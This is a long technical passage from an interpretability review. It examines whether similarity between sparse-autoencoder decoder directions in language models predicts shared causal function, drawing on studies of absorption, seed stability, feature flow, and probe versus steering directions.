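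Learned directions end up near each other because interference between correlated features can help the network rebuild its input. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same block of text, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" correctly raises the rebuilt value for "Christmas". When all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, and the network does not wrongly reconstruct "Christmas". The network could barely rebuild "Beatles" from that word alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation blocks that contained the word. Where similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias suppressed the false positive.

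Clusters were clearest when the network had 200 dimensions. They weakened at 800 but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Filtering out interference requires each direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths of 10,000 directions add up to about 10,000. Projecting the words onto the 200 dimensions in which they vary most brings the total down to 200, which reduces the weight decay penalty.

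These results support a broader version of the superposition hypothesis, in which the data's correlations help determine where features go. They give only a limited reason to expect shared function. In this network, the same vectors write the features in and read them out, so the inner product of two directions equals the amount one feature adds to the other's score before the ReLU. A language model's later layers, however, have their own weights, which can amplify or remove the overlap. Prieto and colleagues leave networks with separate reading and writing weights for future work. Even in their own network, "December" only provides evidence that "Christmas" is present, which doesn't make the two words interchangeable.

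Closeness is more clearly tied to function for words that can replace each other. If two tokens are equally likely in every context, their vectors satisfy $\lambda^\top(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)=0$ for every context vector $\lambda$, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all context vectors. Here closeness follows from having the same role in the model's predictions. But real words are rarely this interchangeable, and words that fit many of the same contexts can have opposite meanings, as "hot" and "cold" do.

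A network can also place things close together because it calculates with their positions. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the data. A linear probe could still read the coordinates of held-out cities from the network's vectors, explaining 98% of the variance. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

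For these cities, closeness does reflect function, since the network needs the coordinates to answer. The evidence is the ablation, because a plot of the vectors would not show whether the network used them. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether an arrangement matches the pattern of which features occur together. If so, correlations may explain the arrangement. Otherwise, the network may be encoding a quantity that it uses. How to distinguish these two cases in a language model remains an open question.

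### The mathematics-and-code lobe

Li and colleagues measured how closely geometry follows co-occurrence in a real dictionary. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, an open model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens. For every pair of features they then calculated the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no records:

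$$\phi = \frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of blocks in which the first feature is active, $p_2$ is the share in which the second is active, and $p_{12}$ is the share in which both are.

Li and colleagues grouped the features by phi, without using the decoder directions. With two groups, one was mostly active on mathematics and code and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. On a two-dimensional map of the decoder directions, each group occupied its own region, which they call a lobe, by analogy with the brain.

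They tested the match between groups and geometry in two ways. First, they regrouped the features by decoder similarity and measured how much one grouping revealed about the other. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the agreement after shuffling the labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, and its accuracy on held-out features was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

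These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. With thousands of features, even a modest association lies many standard deviations from zero. The division is also coarse. Mathematics features tend to lie on one side of the space, but that is little evidence that a feature's nearest neighbour resembles it. Li and colleagues did find that pairs of features with a higher cosine tended to have a higher phi, though the trend was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12.

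Co-occurrence describes when features are active, not what they cause. Features that co-occur in the same blocks may also never be active on the same token. Suppose one feature is active on opening brackets and another on closing brackets, and every block that contains one kind of bracket contains the other. Their phi across blocks is 1, but their co-activation is 0 because no token activates both. If the Jacobian is constant, their effect similarity under ablation is also 0. Li and colleagues did not remove or add any of the features, and they do not explain why the lobes form.

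They also searched the differences between SAE decoder directions for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", but found "mostly noise". They then looked at the model's own activations for pairs of words such as Austria and Vienna, or Switzerland and Bern. The step from country to capital should be the same for both pairs, but the four points were far from forming a parallelogram. In layer 0, such steps varied mainly by word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words.

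Removing such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate groups of word pairs with different relations, made the parallelograms much sharper. Some sharpening was expected, because the method uses labels showing which pairs belong together to find directions along which they agree. But the result does show that ordinary cosine similarity can mix meaning with something as irrelevant as word length. Two words may look close partly because they are equally long, and two pairs with the same relation may look different because their words differ in length.

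### Splitting and absorption

The dictionary can also create closeness that is weak evidence about the network. As a dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several more specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives a simple example from a Gemma-2-2b dictionary, which had separate features for tokens starting with lower-case "l" and capital "L".

Suppose a small dictionary has one feature with direction $g$, active at strength 1 on 100 of 1,000 tokens. A larger dictionary splits it into two features that keep the direction $g$, one active on 60 of those tokens and the other on the remaining 40. The two parts have a decoder similarity of 1, but their co-activation is 0 because no token activates both. Suvorikova and colleagues show that a part's co-activation with the original feature is the square root of the part's share of the original's squared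 activity, which gives $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 0.77, for the first part and $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 0.63, for the second.

The two halves are never active together, so the similarity between the effects of ablating each one is also 0. But steering with one is the same operation as steering with the other.

Absorption happens when one feature implies another. For example, the token "short" always starts with "s". An accurate dictionary would activate both features on that token, but the sparsity penalty is lower if only one is active. The "short" feature's direction can come to include the "starts with S" direction, so the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive on that token without any loss of accuracy.

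Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four perpendicular features. A general feature was active on 25% of inputs, and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE's decoder direction for the specific feature was the sum of the two true directions, and its general feature was inactive whenever the specific one was active. The cosine between the general direction and this sum is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, compared with 0 between the true directions. Co-activation fell from 0.45 for the true features to 0 for the learned ones.

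The table compares these pairs, assuming for the last column that the later layers preserve angles.

| Pair of features | Decoder similarity | Co-activation | Effect similarity under ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and first half | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Original and second half | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| The two halves | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General and specific, true features | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| General and specific, after absorption | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

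A cosine produced by absorption can still reflect a shared effect. In Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues found a dictionary feature that tracked tokens starting with "s" well but was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. The second feature's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first feature's cosine. But the second feature was about five times as active on "short" as the first was on other tokens, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction.

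Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. That part accounted for the effect, though it made up just over 1% of the direction's squared length. A search for the probe's nearest neighbours could easily miss such a feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

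Splitting is harder to interpret because researchers disagree about what the fine-grained features are. They may be features of the network itself that are close together because they need to have similar effects on later layers, in which case their closeness would be evidence of shared function. Or they may be combinations of features that the SAE learns because they reduce the number of active features. Their cosine similarities are compatible with either account.

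### Different seeds, different features

Closeness in an SAE's dictionary depends on the SAE's training as well as the network, so retraining often doesn't reproduce it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features.

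Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of them. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

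Together, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and those dimensions were largely the same from seed to seed. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane but divided it up differently each time. Such crowding can produce very high cosines, since 20 directions spread evenly around a plane are each 18° from their neighbors, a cosine of 0.95. The crowding is much milder in GPT-2, where by one measure the unstable features filled about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. That would raise the cosines expected by chance only slightly.

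Removing unstable features also damaged next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they are active. As a control, they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features were stable, but an automatic labelling method could still give many of them high scores. Reappearance is therefore better evidence that a direction reflects something the network has learned than a plausible label is.

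Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that more crowded features were more likely to reappear in small language models. They had expected crowded features to be the least stable, since an SAE could divide up a crowded region in many ways. They measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It predicted whether a feature would reappear better than any of the five other statistics they tried, including how often the feature was active.

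They then checked whether close features were active on the same tokens. For a stable feature and its closest match in another SAE, the median correlation was 0.90. For a stable feature and its nearest neighbour in the same SAE, it was at most 0.03, no higher than for features chosen at random. This makes sense because each SAE can use only a fixed number of features per token, so activating two that point in nearly the same direction would waste one.

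For features this rare, the correlation is almost the same as co-activation. So if the Jacobian is roughly constant, most of these nearest neighbours must have near-zero effect similarity under ablation, even if steering with them would have similar effects. Two features can be active in the same 256-token block without being active on the same token, so this need not conflict with the lobes that Li and colleagues found.

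Close matches between dictionaries are more promising evidence of shared function, because the matched features have similar activity as well as similar directions. But Lim and colleagues caution that such a match does not establish that the two features play the same causal role. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends counting pairs that pass a test of output effects separately from pairs with high cosine similarity.

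## Does decoder similarity predict causal effect? Tests on dictionary features

The most direct test would compare decoder similarity with effect similarity across thousands of feature pairs from one dictionary. Most intervention studies from 2025 and 2026 instead test whether a feature can replace its closest match in another dictionary, whether removing a feature deactivates a similar one later in the network, or whether a learned direction has the same effect on the output as the true feature. Decoder similarity predicts these outcomes fairly well when they depend only on what features add, but much less well when they also depend on when features are active.

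### Moving features between dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked which features of a large dictionary carry information that a smaller one lacks. Their method, SAE stitching, copies a feature's encoder and decoder directions from the large dictionary into the small one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. They count the feature as novel if the error falls, whereas a rise means the small dictionary already held that information and now includes it twice.

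A short calculation shows why decoder similarity should matter here. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of an activation that the small dictionary fails to rebuild. A new feature with strength $f$ and direction $d$ changes the squared error by

$$\lVert r - f d\rVert^2 - \lVert r\rVert^2 = f^2 - 2f\,r^\top d,$$

so the error falls only if the missing part extends along $d$ by more than half of $f$. If the small dictionary already has a feature with the same direction and the same activity, almost nothing is missing along $d$, and the error rises by about $f^2$.

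Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for one layer of GPT-2 small. Testing every combination of features would take too much computation, so they sorted the larger dictionary's features by their highest decoder similarity with any feature in the smaller one. Inserting features whose best match was below 0.7 into the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error, while inserting those above 0.7 tended to raise it. In the larger dictionary, 657 features fell below the threshold, and inserting them cut the error by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3.

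Features that matched closely across these two dictionaries also tended to be active together. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variance in how similar their activity was. One pair with a cosine of 0.99 was strongly active on the same inputs and promoted similar next tokens. Within one dictionary, however, Lim and colleagues found almost no correlation between the activity of nearest neighbours. The same cosine is therefore better evidence of shared function for features from different dictionaries than for features from the same one.

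The threshold of 0.7 doesn't carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where Leask and colleagues found the dividing line at 0.4 for two public dictionaries. A best match of 0.5 therefore suggests a novel feature in GPT-2 but a redundant one in Gemma. However, the two thresholds are nearly the same relative to chance. The dictionary directions have 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, so both thresholds are about 19 standard deviations above zero, the average similarity between random directions. This agreement may be a coincidence, since the researchers chose both values by exploring the data and tried only two models.

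Reconstruction error is also a lenient test of function, because it is computed without the later layers. A feature could lower the error by restoring a component that has no effect on those layers.

Leask and colleagues also found a way for features to be close without having related functions. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, and it broke each direction into about four parts. The direction for Albert Einstein included parts for science, famous people and words starting with a capital E. The direction for rugby included parts for Ireland and words starting with R. If two directions are each an equal mix of four perpendicular parts and share one part, their cosine is 0.25, which is about seven standard deviations above chance in GPT-2. Features for Einstein and elephants could be that close just because both words start with E. The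 parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so real directions may overlap less neatly than in this example.

### Following features from one layer to the next

If two features in different layers have similar decoder directions, the earlier one may help cause the later one. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues used this idea in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) to trace where features come from. For a feature at the end of a layer, they looked for the most similar feature in three other dictionaries, which covered the previous layer's output, the attention output and the output of the MLP, a small network in each layer that processes each token separately.

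If a feature's only close match is in the previous layer, this suggests that the feature was already there. If the only close match is in the attention or MLP output, the layer probably created the feature. Close matches in both places suggest that the layer modified an existing feature. With no close match, cosine similarity can't show where the feature came from. Repeating this for each layer gives a "flow graph" of the feature's history, without running the model on any text.

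Laptev and colleagues then tested whether matched earlier features caused later ones to activate. They sampled active features at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, subtracted the contribution of a matched earlier feature, and checked whether the later feature switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one picked at random from the five closest. Cosine similarity therefore helps predict causal effect even among a feature's nearest neighbours in another dictionary.

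However, the researchers tested only features with an active match, and they never removed a dissimilar feature. The test can show that close matches are often causes, but not how many causes have a low cosine. Some results suggest that many do. When the researchers sorted active features by which of their matches were also active, the largest group had no active match. When a feature had several active matches, the researchers usually had to remove all of them to switch it off.

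The flow graphs also helped with steering. Removing related features across several layers suppressed scientific topics in generated text better than removing only the initial features. The researchers had checked the feature labels by hand and kept those with a relevant meaning, so the improvement can't be credited to cosine similarity alone. In another case, strong steering with a feature labelled as mentions of London had produced text about fashion. The feature's flow graph contained fashion-related features in earlier layers, which is a possible explanation, but one made after the result was known.

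### The transition atlas

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how many causes are missed by matching features by decoder cosine similarity. They studied the step from layer 7 to layer 8 in Pythia-160M, a small open model, using 20 million tokens of text. Their "transition atlas" lists triples of features, each with a state feature *s* from the residual stream after layer 7, an update feature *u* from the output of layer 8's MLP, and a target feature *t* from the residual stream after layer 8.

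To find candidates, they looked for targets that were more active when *s* and *u* occurred together than the two would predict separately. If $z_t$ is the target's activity, the score is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\mathrm{std}(z_t)}.$$

Filtering left 262,735 triples. For each one, Droste and colleagues took tokens on which both *s* and *u* were active, subtracted the update feature's contribution from the MLP output, and measured the change in the target's activity. They called the effect strong if that activity changed by at least two of the target's standard deviations. 38,125 triples (14.5%) met this threshold.

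The table sorts the triples by the cosine between the decoder directions of the update and target features. The middle row and the last column are calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Update–target cosine | Triples | Strong effects | Share with a strong effect | Share of all strong effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 2,644 | 1,622 | 61.3% | 4.3% |
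| Below 0.5 | 256,880 | 34,249 | 13.3% | 89.8% |
| All | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% | 100% |

A high cosine identifies strong effects with good precision but poor recall. Most of the triples it selects have a strong effect, and at 0.7 or above, the rate of strong effects is nearly five times the average. But a search for update features with a cosine of at least 0.7 would find only about one in 17 of all strong effects. Also accepting triples with a high cosine between the state and target features would still miss 88.0% of strong effects, and lowering both thresholds to 0.4 would miss 62.1%.

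This is partly because a target often has several causes. If a target's direction is the sum of *n* perpendicular contributions of equal size, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two contributions, 0.58 for three and 0.32 for ten. With three or more equal causes, none would pass a threshold of 0.7, although removing any one might switch the target off.

Another part is that decoder similarity compares the wrong pair of vectors for this purpose. The MLP's output goes into the residual stream by simple addition, so no other layer comes between the ablation and the measurement. If the update feature has strength $f_u$ and direction $d_u$, subtracting it lowers the target's score in the encoder by

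$$f_u\, w_t^\top d_u,$$

where $w_t$ is the target's encoder weight vector. The SAE then keeps only the features with the highest scores. The target's decoder direction $d_t$ doesn't appear in the calculation at all. Decoder similarity works as a substitute only to the extent that $d_t$ and $w_t$ point the same way. Many of the misses may therefore come from the choice of vector, and a measure that used $w_t$ might avoid them at no greater cost. Laptev and colleagues point out that earlier work on a related kind of dictionary used products of decoder and encoder weights to trace features through MLPs.

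The definition of a strong effect may also be generous. Most features are inactive on nearly all tokens, so their standard deviations are small. Suppose a target is active at strength 1 on one token in a thousand. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, it is about 0.03, and a change of 6% of the target's usual strength counts as strong. Some of the 38,125 effects could be minor contributions, and one would expect those to have low cosines.

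Droste and colleagues interpret the low-cosine cases as joint effects of the state and update features. The main test doesn't establish this, because it removes only the update feature and only on tokens where the state feature is also active. A smaller experiment gives better evidence: when they ablated the state feature for the 4,096 top-ranked pairs, the update feature changed by at least two standard deviations in 91.9% of them. This effect passes through the MLP, a nonlinear computation that can turn one direction into a completely different one.

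Cosine similarity did better in a larger model, Gemma-3-4B. The researchers tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples and found 12,139 strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 for 53.6% of these and below 0.4 for only 18.9%. A list of the 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosine would have included 68.2% of the strong effects. The 68.2% isn't a recall figure for the whole atlas, because lower-ranked triples weren't tested, but it suggests that how often cosine similarity misses strong effects depends on the model or the dictionaries.

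In these experiments, a high cosine between an update feature and a target means that the MLP is adding something along the target's direction. This doesn't imply that two neighbours in the same dictionary have similar effects on the model's output.

### Matching directions that never activate

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compares learned features with true ones. Its toy network compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The paper trains SAEs with 128 features on this network and pairs each true feature with the closest learned direction. For each pair, it removes the learned direction on inputs that contain only the true feature. Ablation specificity is the drop in the true feature's output divided by the average change in all the other outputs, so a value near 1 means that the ablation affected the target about as much as it affected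 the other outputs on average.

The audit compares a good SAE, which keeps four features active at a time, with a deliberately poor one that keeps 13. Across both, cosine had a correlation of 0.657 with the logarithm of ablation specificity, accounting for about 43% of the variance. A later rerun, which left out matches that were never active, gave correlations of 0.859 for the good SAE and 0.471 for the poor one. Cosine was therefore less informative in the poor SAE, where checking was most needed, although each figure rests on about 20 pairs and a single training run.

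In the first run, 17 of the poor SAE's 22 matches were never active when the true feature was present. The paper's abstract describes these as features that passed the usual test of recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90, but its main text identifies only one of the 17 as passing. In the rerun, the same was true of two of the good SAE's 22 matches and three of the poor SAE's 18 matches with cosines above 0.90. Several of these had cosines above 0.999.

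The audit's explanation makes these failures of near-perfect matches weaker evidence against decoder similarity. All five involved pairs of true features that the network had placed in opposite directions. The SAE learned one direction for each pair, and its encoder can only detect the positive side. For example, one learned feature was always active for true feature 1 and never active for true feature 8, which points in the opposite direction. Because the audit ignores the cosine's sign when matching features, it scored feature 8 as a match of 0.9997. The actual cosine was −0.9997, which is no reason to expect the two to have the same effect.

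Only one never-active match in the rerun had a different cause. It had a cosine of 0.924 with its true feature but was never among the 13 active features because others scored higher. Its score was so close to the cut-off that it failed on a Windows computer but not on the audit's Linux reference computer. A case like this is a real failure of decoder similarity, because the decoder direction can't show whether the encoder will select the feature.

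Ablation and steering also gave different results for the opposite pairs. Removing the learned feature had no effect on feature 8, because the learned feature was already inactive. Steering the network against the learned feature's direction raised feature 8's output with a specificity of 310, compared with 143 to 261 for the other four pairs. The direction is therefore effective for steering feature 8, even though the learned feature's activity can't be used to monitor it.

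The audit then tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small. It estimated directions for 83 concepts, using eight prompts with each concept and eight without, and lowered the match threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the matched features was never active. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, so removing a matched feature typically affected its own concept's tokens little more than those of other concepts. One dictionary feature was the nearest neighbour of eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Poor estimates from so few prompts could explain much of this, but the example shows how an unrelated feature can become the nearest neighbour of many concepts when none of them has a good match.

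### Is decoder similarity the right measure of redundancy?

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) defend decoder similarity as a measure of whether two features in one dictionary are redundant. They argue that two features that add the same thing to the activations represent the same concept, even if their encoders activate them at different times.

Zhang and Wang argue against comparing encoders because they conclude that sparsity determines encoder directions more than meaning does. Activations cluster around their average, so an encoder vector that pointed towards the average would make its feature active on nearly every input. Sparsity prevents this, and in the SAEs they examined, the median angle between encoder vectors and the average activation was 88–93°. The typical angle between a feature's own encoder and decoder was 24–50°. This also matters for the transition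 atlas, because the decoder direction can differ by this much from the vector that detects the feature.

They add that training already discourages redundant encoders, since one feature could replace two that are always active together at the same strength. But the usual training objective doesn't directly penalise two features for having the same decoder direction, so such pairs can persist.

The replacement argument holds for features with identical encoders, but two features with identical decoders can both be needed if their encoders differ. Suppose two features add the same direction on separate sets of inputs. If you delete one, the dictionary can no longer reconstruct the activations on that feature's inputs. Merging them would require one encoder that covers both sets, and an encoder with one weight vector and one threshold may not be able to do this without also being active on inputs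 that lie between the two sets.

To show that decoder similarity tracks meaning, Zhang and Wang compared it with the similarity of features' labels, which a language model had written. Over 95,206 feature pairs from 136 SAEs, the rank correlation was 0.42, and it was positive in 130 of the SAEs. The relationship is consistent but moderate, and the comparison did not measure the features' causal effects.

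They also tested the effects of one pair directly. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder similarity was 0.74, but the cosine between their encoder vectors was only 0.21. In a sample of text, the first feature was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only seven times.

Zhang and Wang steered with each of the two features on 18 prompts where neither was naturally active, using pushes of equal size. Both features raised the score of the token "aim", by averages of 0.56 and 0.61, and the cosine between their effects was 0.943. They call this feature sharding, in which an SAE spreads one direction over several features that are active in different contexts.

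These two features are nearly interchangeable for steering, but ablating them changes the model's output on mostly different tokens. If each feature had the same strength whenever it was active, their co-activation would be $7/\sqrt{316 \times 57}$, or about 0.05. Effect similarity under ablation is roughly co-activation multiplied by the cosine of the effects, so it would also be about 0.05.

This also resolves much of the apparent conflict with the audit. The audit shows that a feature's decoder direction doesn't predict whether the feature will be active, a role Zhang and Wang attribute to the encoder. In the toy network's opposite pairs and the two Pythia-160M features, steering along a direction has an effect even where ablation would have little or none. Decoder similarity is therefore a relevant measure for steering, apart from any change later layers make to the angle, but monitoring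 and ablation also require measuring activity.

It is less clear how common sharding is. Among pairs with similar decoders in a wider sample, 21.5% had features that were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one feature was active mostly where the other was, as can happen with absorption. The rest fitted neither pattern. The researchers tested the output effects of only one pair in detail, so the cosine of 0.943 doesn't show how pairs at 0.74 usually behave. They also state that low redundancy and their other criteria are necessary for good features but don't guarantee that the model uses the features causally.

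Close pairs are more common among a dictionary's most active features. Zhang and Wang ranked features by their average share of the total activity, and the top quarter had 1.64 times as many neighbours with decoder similarity above 0.7 as the average feature. These features also contribute most to a reconstruction, so a test on them may not represent the rest of the dictionary.

### One feature, many effects

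Comparing the effects of two features is harder if neither has a consistent effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests whether a feature's effect is consistent by removing the same feature in many contexts. It uses three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the output of layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B.

The method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, takes up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active. In each one, it runs the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature and records the change in every next token's score. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in context $i$ and there are $n$ contexts, the basic measure of consistency is the average cosine over all pairs of contexts:

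$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_k).$$

A value of $C$ near 1 means that removing the feature changes the scores in nearly the same direction every time. When $C$ is low, further tests are used to check for other patterns, such as two opposite directions or effects confined to a few dimensions. Decoder similarity can't detect this variation because removing a feature always subtracts the same direction from the activation. All changes in the direction of its effect come from the later layers.

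The study distinguishes value-like features from pointer-like features, terms borrowed from programming. A value-like feature carries a particular piece of information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. The effect of a value-like feature should be fairly stable, while the effect of a pointer-like feature should change with the word it helps to copy.

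To find value-like candidates, the researchers searched for a small set of features that could change the country the model associates with a city. To find pointer-like ones, they used four tasks: copying, matching words to labels, applying made-up rules and translating. They kept features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of examples. Translation is a mixed case because the prompt sets the task but the model has to know the words.

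| Features | Number | One consistent direction | Effects in a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14.0%) |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36.3%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30.3%) |

The total of 239 pointer-like entries combines all four tasks, so it can count a feature more than once. Of these entries, 74 had diffuse effects and 159 fitted none of the patterns. Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, only 25 had one consistent direction.

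Weak or irrelevant features don't explain the pointer-like results. In the TopK SAE, removing all nine features selected for the word-matching task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples the model had originally answered correctly. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The nine selected features therefore matter to the task as a group, although none of them had a single consistent direction.

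The value-like results are harder to interpret. The method selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and they are unlikely to all be mainly about countries. The analysis also includes any nonzero effect and scales it to length 1. A feature with tiny, erratic effects therefore counts as much as an important one, which could make consistent effects look rarer than they are among the features researchers would use. All the results come from one layer of one model.

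Even so, they make it difficult to define a feature's function as a fixed list of tokens that it promotes. A copying feature's operation is stable, but the tokens it promotes depend on the prompt, so a small set of test prompts can give a misleading picture of the feature.

Two features can still share a function when their effects vary in this way. Suppose a feature raises the score of whichever word the prompt requires. Over 64 prompts with different answers, its effects could all be perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine of zero. An exact copy would still have an effect similarity of 1 with the original, because Suvorikova and colleagues define effect similarity by comparing two features on the same input. Averaging each feature's effects over the prompts before comparing them would remove most of the signal, since the average of 64 perpendicular effects is an eighth as long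 as each one. Tests of neighbouring features therefore need to compare their effects prompt by prompt.

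## The best direction for detecting a concept and the best for changing it

Each dictionary feature has one set of weights for detecting something and another for adding it to the activations. When researchers derive a direction from labelled examples, they often use it for both. For instance, they may train a probe to detect true answers, then steer with the probe's weight vector to make the model more truthful. But the direction that best separates two classes can be nearly perpendicular to the one that best moves activations from one class to the other, even when both come from the same examples, so researchers can't assume that the best direction for detection is also the best for steering.

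### What a probe corrects for

Suppose examples with and without a concept form two clouds of points in activation space, with the same spread but different centres. The mean difference $\Delta\mu$ runs from one centre to the other. If the clouds are Gaussian, the direction that separates them best is the Fisher discriminant,

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, which describes how examples of the same class vary. Logistic regression, the most common way to train a probe, finds the same direction if it has enough data of this kind. The inverse covariance lowers the weight on directions in which each class varies a lot, because a difference between the classes is harder to detect there.

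In a two-dimensional example with $\Sigma_W = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$ and $\Delta\mu = (10, 1)$, the standard deviations are 10 and 1. The class means therefore differ by one standard deviation on each coordinate, so both coordinates are equally informative. The probe is $(10/100, 1/1) = (0.1, 1)$, which points mostly along the second axis, while the mean difference points mostly along the first. The cosine between them is only 0.2.

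The probe detects the concept better than the mean difference does. If you score each example by its inner product with the probe, a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the mean difference. This probability is the AUROC, a standard measure of detection, and chance is 50%.

The two directions have very different effects when used for steering. Adding (10, 1) moves the average example without the concept exactly to the average example with it. A step of the same length along the probe is about (1, 10). This is a tenth of a standard deviation on the first coordinate and ten on the second, so it produces an activation unlike any in either class.

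A cosine of 0.2 is the lowest possible for this covariance. If the largest variance in any direction is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the cosine between the probe and the mean difference is at least $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(\kappa+1)$, which is 0.2 when $\kappa$ is 100 and 0.02 when $\kappa$ is 10,000. Unequal variances alone can therefore make the cosine close to zero.

The covariance contains no information about the later layers, so none of this proves that the mean difference steers better. If those layers scored the concept with the probe's own weights, (0.1, 1), a step along the probe would have five times the effect of an equally long step along the mean difference. If they used only the first coordinate, the mean difference would have ten times the effect of the probe. Only an experiment can show which case is closer for a given model.

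### From a probe's weights to an activation pattern

Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings with linear classifiers face the same problem. A classifier can put a large weight on a coordinate that carries no information about the concept. Suppose the first coordinate is the concept plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best classifier has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate removes the noise. The difference between the class means points along (1, 0), because the second coordinate has the same average in both classes.

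*On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) showed how to convert a classifier's weights $w$ into the corresponding activation pattern by multiplying them by $\Sigma_h$, the covariance matrix of all the activations from both classes combined. Each entry of $\Sigma_h w$ is the covariance between one coordinate and the classifier's score, so it shows how that coordinate tends to change as the score rises.

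For the Fisher discriminant, Sadeghi and Becker show that this pattern is the mean difference up to scale:

$$\Sigma_h w = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of examples with the concept. In the first example, with equally large classes, the conversion turns (0.1, 1) into (15, 1.5), which is 1.5 times the mean difference. Anyone comparing a probe with a mean difference can apply this conversion first. Here it raises the cosine from 0.2 to 1, showing that the two directions describe the same difference between the classes.

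### From the probe to the mean difference in small steps

Sadeghi and Becker tested where between the probe and the mean difference detection and steering each work best. They defined a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

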